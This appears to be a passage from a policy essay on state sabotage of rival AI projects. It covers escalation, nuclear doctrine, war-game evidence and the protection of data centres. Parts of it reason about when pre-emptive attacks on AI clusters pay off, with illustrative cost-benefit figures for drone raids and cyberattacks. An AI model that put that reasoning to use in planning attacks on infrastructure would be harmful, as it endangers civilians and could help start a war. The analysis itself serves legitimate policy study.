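Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that develop AI over many rounds, with a chance p in each round that AGI does not arrive. Careful development can be stable in a prisoner's dilemma if it brings a large enough benefit in each round. When c is 10 and neither country changes course later, careful development has to yield about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone if p is 0.9, and 14 more if p is 0.5. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It becomes easier if countries can detect cheating and respond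 by accelerating in later rounds.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage as an explicit choice for the United States and China. The first model is again a prisoner's dilemma, played once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable.

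MAIM's proponents hope that states will be ready to sabotage each other but will rarely need to. In Root's first model, by contrast, both countries sabotage each other, even though both would be better off if neither did. This result follows from the assumption that each country always benefits from sabotaging the other. The outcome could be different if sabotage brought heavy retaliation, or if each country could hold back on condition that the other did too.

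Root also reaches a different conclusion from Abraham and colleagues about repeated play. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier because a player can punish cheating later. It helps less if a single breakthrough or successful strike could end the contest, since the loser might never get another turn. Root still finds that cooperation may be possible when the models include growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This agrees with the coordination game, in which a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible.

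### What governments and analysts believe

All these incentives depend on whether leaders think a lead in AI would be decisive. American officials have come close to saying it would be. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy declaring that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. This shows a belief in the military value of speed, but not necessarily that one model could settle the competition for good.

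Some Americans outside government also believe a lasting lead is achievable. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. It was arguing for tighter controls on Chinese access to chips and American models, which could benefit it commercially.

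*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might find that too expensive or impractical.

Chinese leaders have treated AI as a strategic technology since at least 2017, when the government's development plan called it a new focus of international competition. But China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, according to China-US Focus, and the country's approach relies mainly on applying AI. CNAS judges that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Chinese leaders may be less afraid of losing a race to AGI than Americans expect, or they may not discuss that fear in public.

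The best-known Russian statement on AI is President Putin's remark to students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. The remark is old and doesn't indicate when Russia might act to stop another country. Russia's worries about its nuclear deterrent, which led it to develop the Poseidon torpedo, may be better evidence of what would alarm it.

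Belief in a decisive advantage therefore seems strongest in the country that is ahead. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, this suggests that an American attempt to keep a lead is more likely than a Chinese attempt to break one. CNAS has recommended that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and describes missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option.

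*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry editorial response in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the idea of such strikes between nuclear powers a dangerous delusion and warned that it might become official policy. Neither the think tank nor the newspaper sets government policy. But Chinese planners who read the proposal could come to think a US attack is more likely, even if no American official has endorsed the proposal. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which gives the two governments a way to discuss such fears.

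In a crisis, officials' beliefs about AI could also determine how carefully they check the evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to have it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

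## How sabotage could widen into war

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project will usually want to keep the clash small. Whether the clash stays small depends largely on what the victim thinks the sabotage was for and on what else relied on the damaged equipment.

### From discovery to retaliation

Suppose engineers investigating repeated shutdowns at an AI campus find foreign malware in its cooling system. They may not be able to tell from the code whether the intruders wanted to spy on the project, slow it down, or be ready to close the site in a war. The government would order a wider search, which might turn up malware in power companies and ports too. Intruders could have put it there years earlier for unrelated reasons, but officials who discover it all in the same week might think it was preparation for a general attack.

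In CSIS's July 2026 exercise, members of Congress played the US government during an imagined crisis over Taiwan. CSIS notes that even a few days' disruption at ports would occupy senior officials while they worked out whether China was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. They would face the same doubt about a stalled training run, with less experience to guide them. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says misunderstandings are likely because governments are acting on expectations about what AI will do.

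Finding the culprit takes time as well. *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes seven two-hour RAND games in which players acted as senior American officials. In the scenario, China exploited public anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible and to choose a response in time for it to help, partly because protest, foreign influence and hacking were hard to tell apart. The designers chose the attacks in advance, so the games are evidence about how well officials would cope, but not about how likely such attacks are.

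A government that thinks it knows who carried out the sabotage may retaliate in kind. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) defines stability as negative feedback, in which a move in one direction creates pressure to move back. Suppose, for illustration, that the first attack does 10 units of damage. If each retaliation does 70 per cent as much damage as the previous attack, the damage falls below 2 units by the sixth attack, but at 130 per cent it rises to about 37.

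An exchange of sabotage can escalate even if both governments only want to retaliate in proportion, because they may judge the damage differently. The attacker sees little of the damage inside a foreign company and may underestimate it. The victim counts the lost work, the cost of the investigation and the fear that more malware remains.

Retaliation can also spread to other kinds of target, because the victim may find nothing equivalent to hit. After Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, Iran could not easily retaliate against American ones. Between 2011 and 2013, according to a later US indictment, hackers working for Iran's government disrupted the websites of dozens of American financial companies. In 2012, malware that American officials attributed to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Stuxnet may not have been the only motive, since Iran was also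 under sanctions. The episode did not lead to war, but it drew in banks and a third country that had nothing to do with enrichment.

If a rival sabotaged one of a country's few large AI projects, that country might attack the rival's ports, satellites or chip suppliers instead of retaliating in kind. Many of those suppliers are in allied countries.

The saboteur may also escalate if its first attempts fail. If Mazarr is right that a rival has too many AI-related targets to disable without nuclear weapons, a government that starts with malware and sees its rival recover will have to attack something more important or accept that its threat has failed.

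### Two governments, two ladders

MAIM's escalation ladder, which runs from espionage to hostilities beyond AI, is meant to make such exchanges easier to control. If both governments know the ladder, the victim of a spoiled training run can see that the attacker stopped well short of missiles. It can then respond with similar severity, and the attacker can recognise that response as restrained.

Two governments can limit a conflict by choosing milder attacks only if they roughly agree on which attacks are milder. They may disagree about whether to judge an attack by the weapon or by its effects, which Hoover Institution slides (2020) list as a debate in research on cyber escalation. Suppose one government considers any cyberattack milder than any missile strike. It hacks the electricity grid that supplies a rival's AI campus, and a nearby city loses power for two days. The rival judges attacks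 by the harm they do to people, so it fires a missile at an empty data centre, which it considers a milder attack. Each government thinks it has shown restraint and that the other has escalated.

Countries also have different ideas about deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Dima Adamsky's research into strategic cultures. American and other Western theorists tend to treat the use of force as a failure of deterrence, whereas Russia sees deterrence as continuing through a conflict. The United States could therefore mistake a limited Russian attack, intended as a warning, for the start of a war. Lonergan also notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. Agreeing on how to rank a dozen kinds of sabotage would presumably be harder.

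Private ownership of AI systems and compute makes it harder for a government to show restraint after an attack. Syria could ignore the bombing of al-Kibar partly because Israel kept quiet about it. An American listed company generally has to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, although the attorney general can allow a delay on national security grounds. A government that wanted to settle the matter quietly might have to answer questions about it in public.

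### Data centres with civilian and military users

Even if two governments agree on the escalation ladder, a limited attack can look like a larger one when the target has several users. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examined this problem in the systems that armed forces use to command their weapons and detect attacks, many of which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles but can also help defend against conventional ones.

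Acton describes three ways in which an attack on such a system during a conventional war could lead to nuclear war:

- In crisis instability, the victim fears losing its ability to retaliate and considers using nuclear weapons while it still can.
- In "misinterpreted warning", the victim takes an attack meant to help the enemy's conventional forces for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- In the "damage-limitation window", the victim fears that it will soon lose the means to limit the damage from a nuclear war, such as missile defences, and acts before it does.

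Data centres could become entangled in the same way. A cloud provider may handle bank payments, hospital records and military logistics in the same building. American military bases also buy most of their electricity from commercial grids, though important ones have generators. A saboteur who cut the power to an AI campus during a crisis might also black out a nearby bomber base, where officers would not know that the target was a training run.

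Frontier training clusters are probably not part of any country's nuclear command system today. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, the American one consists of more than 250 ground, space, undersea and airborne systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in March 2025 that AI would help people understand a situation and decide faster. His statement leaves open which computers would run the AI and how much nuclear planners would come to rely on them.

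The damage-limitation window would matter more if armed forces used large clusters to direct missile defence. A country that had lost two of its four clusters to sabotage might feel pressure to act before it lost the other two, even if the saboteur had only wanted to delay a commercial model.

A government could reduce these dangers by keeping military work out of commercial AI campuses and telling its rivals so. But it might prefer to keep them unsure, because a rival that suspects a campus of supporting nuclear forces has more reason not to attack it. This protects the campus with little effort, but a rival that guesses wrong could set off a nuclear crisis.

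The essay also warns that corrupted data could damage the features that maintain human control of an AI system that supports nuclear forces. An attack meant only to mislead the system might therefore make it behave unpredictably. Nuclear powers might eventually agree, openly or tacitly, not to tamper with such systems in this way.

### When nuclear powers might answer a non-nuclear attack

American policy allows a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved that option for "extreme circumstances", including significant attacks on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review was less specific but kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of highly destructive non-nuclear attacks. Neither review mentioned AI data centres.

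The nuclear doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024 is more specific. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks critically important state or military facilities in a way that would disrupt a nuclear response. It also allows their use if a conventional attack critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, or if Russia has reliable information that a massed attack by aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed its border.

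China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. As written, this promise rules out a nuclear response to any disabling attack that did not use nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon has judged in its reports on China's armed forces that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or command system. Some Chinese strategists have also debated how the promise would apply in that case.

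North Korea has gone furthest in threatening nuclear retaliation. Under its 2022 policy, quoted in the Modern War Institute essay, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system.

An attack on a campus that only trained commercial models would probably not meet the Russian or Chinese threshold, but it might meet the American one if it caused enough damage to civilians. An attack on a data centre that supported nuclear command could meet all three, if the Pentagon is right about China.

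A state may not use nuclear weapons even when an attack crosses one of these thresholds. In June 2025, drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. It may have judged that its missiles and submarines still gave it a secure second strike. Governments write such doctrines to discourage attacks, so the doctrines are an uncertain guide to what a leader would do after one.

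### What surveys and war games show

Surveys suggest that people are less inclined to retaliate against cyberattacks than against bombings. In a 2019 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against attacks with comparable effects carried out by other means, even when they thought the cyberattack had done as much damage. In an online survey of 800 people described in The Monkey Cage (2018), respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time, though the choice seemed to depend on whether the countries involved were democracies.

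Sabotage of a training run would do ordinary people little visible harm, so public pressure to retaliate might be weaker still. But officials would probably make the important decisions in secret. As in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, the officials' response might depend on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. If they think the sabotage has deprived their country of that advantage, it may not matter to them that the attack used only software.

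The same doubt applies to research on how governments behave. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that governments will rarely answer a cyberattack with physical force, because cyberattacks usually do limited damage. (Borghard also wrote the 2025 essay, under the name Lonergan.) In 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. If a government believed that a cyberattack on its AI project would decide which country dominated the next century, it would not see the damage as limited, and the main reason to expect restraint would disappear.

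The most detailed experiment, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), was a war game about hacking and nuclear weapons with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering nuclear use.

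The researchers randomly told each team whether it could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and whether the neighbour could hack the team's. In both cases, they described the hack as very likely to stop nuclear launches, for an unknown length of time.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the hack, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
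|---|---|---|---|
| A hack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A hack and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | none provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none provided | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the idea that fear of losing their weapons makes people strike first. Many of their players said that doubts about whether the weapons would work had made them more cautious. The teams that could hack the enemy were more aggressive. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included hacking in the plan. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no hack wrote one into their plans anyway, without any information about whether it would work.

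If the four groups were about the same size, the nuclear figures represent roughly six teams in one group and three in the other, so the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The difference between the teams with a hack and those without is harder to attribute to chance.

The game had other limits. The teams faced no live opponent, only 16 per cent of the players identified themselves as nuclear experts, and the researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than most real ones would be. The scenario also began with a territorial dispute, and the hackers targeted a nuclear command system, which would be more frightening to lose than a company's AI cluster.

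Overconfidence seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to AI. Officials with secret access to a rival's cluster may assume their access will work and plan other attacks around it, especially if they expect to lose it soon. Schneider and colleagues also found that some vulnerable teams delegated launch decisions to junior commanders or machines. The owner of a vulnerable AI project might similarly let AI agents counterattack without human approval.

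RAND designed a game called Breakwater to examine when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND presents what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater cannot yet show how often sabotage would escalate.

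### Whether AI makes escalation more likely

Lonergan is wary of sweeping claims about AI and deterrence, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many military uses and its effects may conflict. AI that analyses intelligence well could help a government understand its rival and avoid mistakes, but it could also help the rival deceive that government. Fast, autonomous weapons make a threat to retaliate more believable, but they make it harder to reassure an opponent that it will be safe if it complies, since nobody may be able to stop the weapons in time.

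Automated defences could pose a serious problem for MAIM by preventing reassurance. A defence that counterattacked within seconds would leave the victim's government no time to back down after a mild attack, or to read a private message explaining what the saboteur wanted.

Lonergan also expects it to be harder to deter a state from developing superintelligence than from using a particular military AI system in a particular way. Governments have similarly failed to deter hacking in general but have sometimes deterred it in specific cases. Lonergan still allows that threats to power supplies, data centres and chips might influence a rival.

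The essay gives good reason to doubt that AI must make every crisis worse, but it is less reassuring about a crisis in which both governments believe AI will decide their future. It mostly considers AI as it existed in 2025, so it is weaker evidence about a sudden leap in capability.

### Remote sites and cyberweapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Distance would protect city residents from blast and fire, but few people work in a data centre, and most of the harm to civilians may come from losing its services. The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, for example, disrupted payments and supermarkets far from the damaged buildings.

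The United States had a similar disappointment with its missile silos, most of which are in thinly populated states. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that a Soviet attack on them might kill 15,000 to 25,000 people. Five years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates as high as 20 million deaths, mainly from radioactive fallout. A burning data centre produces no fallout, but its effects also reach people far away.

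Data centres in remote places can be close to nuclear forces. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has several large data centres and lies next to F. E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates 150 nuclear missiles in silos across three states. China has encouraged companies to build data centres in western and northern regions that include Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where it has built new missile silos. A cruise missile heading for a data centre in such a region could look like an attack on the silos until shortly before it landed.

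Separating AI training from other computing would contain the damage better than distance alone. A campus that only trained models, with its own power supply and no military customers, could be destroyed without shutting down hospitals or alarming nuclear commanders. But it would also be a more tempting target. As an invented example, if a mixed-use campus has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, and an attack has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war, the overall risk of war is 1 per cent. If separation cuts the chance that an attack leads to war to 5 per cent, the overall risk falls unless attacks become at least four times as likely. Companies would also lose money, because they could no longer switch chips between training and serving customers.

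The preference for cyberattacks over missiles is better supported, since the surveys suggest that victims react less strongly to cyberattacks. An article in War on the Rocks argues that cyberattacks usually destroy less and so seem easier to carry out and to absorb. Governments may therefore use them more often. If a missile strike had a 15 per cent chance of starting a war and a cyberattack only 2 per cent, ten independent cyberattacks would have about an 18 per cent chance of starting one.

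Unlike a missile, malware can also spread beyond its target. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, shut down the shipping company Maersk and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion worldwide. Stuxnet spread too, but it did little harm elsewhere because its designers wrote it to damage only a particular arrangement of centrifuge equipment. A cyberattack on one company's training software would be fairly easy to contain if its designers took similar care. An attack on the grid or on a widely used cloud service would be much harder to contain, and might do more harm to civilians than a missile fired at an isolated building.

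## Whether protecting data centres stabilises or destabilises

States can respond to the threat of sabotage by burying data centres, defending them against drones, spreading them out or improving their cybersecurity. Analysts disagree sharply about whether this would keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, compare a fortified data centre to a missile defence system, which can make its owner more willing to take aggressive steps. They want states to agree to avoid such fortification, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defence in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Their critics at RAND, Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, want more protection, which they compare to the secure second-strike forces that discouraged attacks during the Cold War.

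### Two Cold War analogies

Missile defence worried strategists because it can make a first strike more tempting by giving the most help to the side that strikes first. Suppose one state has 100 interceptors and its enemy has 200 missiles. If the enemy fires them all, it overwhelms the defence. But if the state with the interceptors destroys 180 of the missiles on the ground, it might stop the remaining 20.

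The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences but allowed each superpower two small sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Defending silos worried strategists less than defending cities, because it helped a country's missiles survive an attack but left its people exposed to retaliation. The treaty therefore offers some support to both sides of the AI debate, depending on whether a data centre is more like a city or a silo.

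For MAIM's proponents, a data centre is like a city in nuclear deterrence, because fear of losing it restrains its owner. In their view, a government that expects its project to survive any attack can pursue superintelligence without worrying that rivals will stop it. The RAND analysts worry instead that a government might think it can wreck its rival's AI industry in one blow and get away with it, a temptation they believe protection removes.

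Neither silo protection nor missile defence is a close analogy for protecting a data centre. Protecting a silo preserves the owner's ability to retaliate, whereas protecting a data centre helps stop an attack from succeeding but adds little to that ability. An AI project that survives an attack also keeps improving, which a surviving missile does not. Unlike a missile defence, which has no use until somebody launches missiles, a well-protected data centre serves customers every day and is also safer from terrorists and criminals.

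The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly AI could bring a decisive advantage. If the advantage comes gradually, a state that cannot disable its rival's project still has time to catch up or find countermeasures, and protection mainly prevents rash attacks. If it comes within months, protection could take away that state's last chance to prevent its defeat.

### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

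Mazarr calls the alternative to MAIM Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** Each learns as much as it can about the other's AI programmes, and about accidents and misuse.
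- **Investment.** The United States keeps up in developing and applying AI, so that it never falls far enough behind to panic.
- **Resilience.** It protects its AI industry, and prepares the rest of society to keep working through cyberattacks and other disasters.

Mazarr considers the last element the most important, and admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The resilience is meant to preserve the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so the second strike in this analogy relies on the whole country's capabilities rather than on any one data centre.

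The strategy depends on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects, but Mazarr concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change governments' calculations. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is not such a threshold, but it leaves less time to adjust.

AGI Rideout relies less on Chinese cooperation. Its strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Resilience makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed. The counters are a safeguard in case the rival gets ahead, and they should also make Americans less desperate to stop the rival beforehand.

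An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the organisations that would do this work: a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses, and a Strategic AI Response Agency to help develop countermeasures quickly. The critique argues that it is inconsistent to reject MAIM because governments can't tell when a rival is close to AGI, but rely on an intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications in time. This is a fair worry about software, but physical weapons need factories and tests, which spies are more likely to notice than a change in how a company trains its models.

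The critique's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that if AI can rapidly improve itself, a country that rides out the transition may only postpone its defeat, because each countermeasure will be out of date by the time it is ready. The same fear of a sudden advantage motivates MAIM. Even then, rideout would protect the country from an attack on its data centres.

### Burial and air defence

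Burying a large data centre is expensive, though probably affordable for a frontier developer. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, says a hardened underground data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one on the surface (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). If a gigawatt campus needed three million square feet, burying it would add about $3 billion, about a tenth of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is expected to cost.

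Delay is a bigger obstacle. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three on the surface. That estimate may be too low, because Hall sells bunkers and so has reason to make burial sound practical, and most of Hall's clients want fairly small facilities. Another estimate in the debate over MAIM is that burial takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, which would be four and a half to 15 years based on Hall's figures for surface sites. Even four and a half years is longer than many forecasts of the time left before AI automates its own research.

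A buried campus also has to get rid of its heat. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing a gigawatt of it by evaporation alone would take roughly 36,000 tonnes of water a day. The cooling equipment and power lines would have to reach the surface somewhere, and an attacker could hit them there. Burial would therefore protect the chips but might not keep them running. It would also make repairs and expansion harder, a serious drawback for companies that replace their chips every few years.

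Companies have put data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves, but these are generally far smaller than a frontier campus. After Ukraine's strikes, the state-owned telecommunications company Rostelecom raised the idea of moving some Russian data centres underground in talks with the mining company Norilsk Nickel, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). Cawley's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) reports that Russia also wants to disguise sites on the surface. Camouflage might confuse a drone's camera, but it would not hide a large site's heat from an infrared satellite.

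Air defences are quicker to install. The UAE plans to add interceptors and jamming equipment to its AI campus, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling, according to sources cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These measures should help against a small raid, but a large one could exhaust the interceptors. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while an Iranian-designed attack drone costs tens of thousands.

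Karl Mueller's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues points out that a low chance of success does not deter an attack that costs very little. If a raid by 100 drones costs $5 million and has a 2 per cent chance of destroying a $30 billion cluster, the expected damage is $600 million, or 120 times the price of the raid. A better defence would reduce that ratio, but the attacker would probably need another reason to hold back, such as fear of retaliation.

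### Dispersal and distributed training

Dispersal, which the UAE also plans, gives an attacker more places to find and hit, but every site needs its own power connection, cooling and guards. Reuters could not establish how much this would add to cost or construction time. Dispersal also makes air defence harder, because a battery that could protect one large campus can't protect ten small ones far apart.

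Dispersal works well for ordinary services because each site can answer customers' requests independently. If one site is lost, the others can take over its work, provided they have spare chips. Training a single model is harder to spread out because the sites have to combine their updates to the model.

In the simplest method, every site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes and average them. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange involves sending about two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. If the computation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips are idle more than 60 per cent of the time.

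The sites could solve this by exchanging results less often. If they trained separately for 100 steps between exchanges, the chips would be idle for less than 2 per cent of the time. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described such a method, DiLoCo. In their experiments, eight groups of chips did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. However, the models were far smaller than frontier models, and the sites' copies can diverge if they go too long without an exchange.

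Developers are already spreading training across sites for commercial reasons, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could train models together. A few very large sites are much easier to coordinate than dozens of small ones, because each site must have enough chips to hold the whole model and the slowest can delay the rest. The cables between sites would also become targets.

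Distributed training would weaken MAIM more than almost any other measure. In the earlier example, raising the number of sites an attacker had to disable from five to 20 reduced the chance of success in a single raid from 33 per cent to 1 per cent. A run across 20 sites could also continue, more slowly, after losing several of them. It might also use ordinary buildings that a company had put up for other purposes, instead of a bunker.

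### Backups and cybersecurity

Copying a model's weights to other regions costs almost nothing compared with training it. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted by Jones, considers duplication the cheapest way to protect data in general. A copy for resuming an unfinished training run must include extra records and may be several times as large as the weights, but it can still be moved within hours.

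However, each copy gives thieves another target. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier* warns that a provider may also break the law if it moves sensitive data abroad to protect it from an attack. Governments could allow such transfers in advance, perhaps to sites in allied countries.

Backups weaken MAIM less than distributed training does, because they don't provide new chips. They also protect companies from fires and software errors.

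Stronger cybersecurity takes longer, probably years if companies aim for RAND's highest security level. MAIM's proponents have reason to want some of this work, because they also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. A company could in theory secure its finished models and leave its training systems easier to disrupt, but many of the same accounts, networks and employees give access to both.

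The order in which a state fixes its weaknesses could affect how violent an attack would be. If it improves its cybersecurity and leaves its data centres exposed, a determined rival has few options except bombing them. If it buries the data centres first, the rival can still try malware. Better cybersecurity might therefore prevent most sabotage but make the remaining attacks more dangerous.

An attacker can also choose whichever weakness remains, as Mueller observes, so a bunker is of limited use if its only transformer is outside and unprotected. Protection immediately costs companies money and slows their work, but they may never benefit from it. Companies that doubt the danger will resist protective measures, and the US government has limited power to make them comply.

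### The danger period

A state that begins to fortify its AI projects may provoke the attack it fears. Its rival may have been willing to wait and see whether a project became dangerous, because it could disable the project later. Waiting becomes riskier once the rival expects to lose that option.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a probability p that a project will turn into a bid for dominance. The rival would lose 100 if the bid succeeded. Attacking the project would mean a loss of 30, with an 80 per cent chance of stopping it for good. If the rival waits until it knows what the project is for, it attacks only if the project is a bid for dominance, and its expected loss is 50p. If it attacks now, its expected loss is 30 + 20p, which is higher unless p is 1, so it waits.

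If the project is about to move into a bunker that the rival cannot damage, the rival expects to lose 100p by waiting. The rival now does better by attacking before the move if p is above 0.375.

| What the rival expects | Attacking early is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| No new protection | no value below 1 |
| Protection that cuts a later attack's chance of success to 50% | 0.50 |
| A bunker that it cannot damage | 0.375 |
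| The same bunker, if an attack costs 60 because of the risk of war | 0.75 |

Partial protection is less provocative than complete protection in this example, and a strong threat of retaliation can outweigh the temptation. The value of p also depends on what the rival believes about AI. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military advantages of AGI while its rival feels insecure. But companies influence those beliefs more than governments do, and they attract investors by promising dramatic results.

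The numbers are based on the assumption that one attack is decisive. If the owner can rebuild, it will probably do so underground, much as Iraq moved to secret nuclear work after the attack on its Osirak reactor. An early attack would then delay the owner for a while but make a later attack harder.

Iran's fortification of its nuclear programme put pressure on Israel to attack early, but not enough to outweigh the reasons against it. In 2012, as Iran moved uranium enrichment into the mountain at Fordow, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the programme was entering a "zone of immunity" in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop it, and argued for attacking soon. Israel did not attack that year, partly because the United States opposed an attack and had heavier bombs that might still reach the site. American aircraft bombed Fordow in 2025.

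The risk of attack would probably be greatest shortly before a bunker was finished. The chips would remain exposed until they were moved in, and bombing an empty excavation would achieve little, so a rival could watch the digging for years while it gathered intelligence and negotiated. The approaching move would give the rival a deadline for bombing the surface data centre, because the chips would be harder to destroy underground.

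A cybersecurity overhaul could cause a more sudden crisis. A state with malware inside an AI company might lose it within days of the overhaul starting, so it might use the malware first. The company could reduce this risk by making its changes quietly and all at once. Large building projects can seldom be kept secret, though, and a rival that discovered a hidden bunker would be more likely to assume the worst.

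### Protecting services without shielding a race

Some measures mostly keep everyday services running, and others mostly help a frontier project survive. The table compares what each measure protects and what a foreign government could observe.

| Measure | Effect on everyday services | Effect on frontier training | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying a large campus | Protects them if power and cooling survive | Protects the chips well | Digging, years in advance |
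| Air defence | Protects against small raids | Protects against small raids | Radars and launchers |
| Spare capacity at scattered sites | Protects them well | Helps little unless the sites can train together | Buildings, but not their use |
| Distributed training | Little | Protects it well | Very little |
| Copies of the weights | Helps if there are spare chips | Lets work resume elsewhere | Nothing |
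| Stronger cybersecurity | Protects them | Protects it | Little, except lost access |

Mueller argues that most of these measures should not alarm anyone, because they provide little offensive power. That is true of a concrete roof or a backup generator, but it does not address the concern of MAIM's proponents about what the protected project will produce. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and warn that a hidden, heavily fortified race would cause panic. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* similarly warns that Beijing could read American fortification as preparation for a technological monopoly.

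The size of a protected data centre could help an observer tell whether it shelters essential services or a state's effort to win an AI race. The UAE is considering mountain sites for its most sensitive data, including military data. A 20-megawatt bunker could run only about 10,000 to 13,000 chips, one-fiftieth as many as a gigawatt campus. A state that put essential services such as hospital and banking systems in small bunkers, and left its largest clusters on the surface, would do little to shield its AI race effort from attack.

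Technical progress could blur that distinction. If distributed training improves, many small bunkers could work as one large one. A fleet of protected servers could also switch from serving customers to automated AI research without any change visible to satellites.

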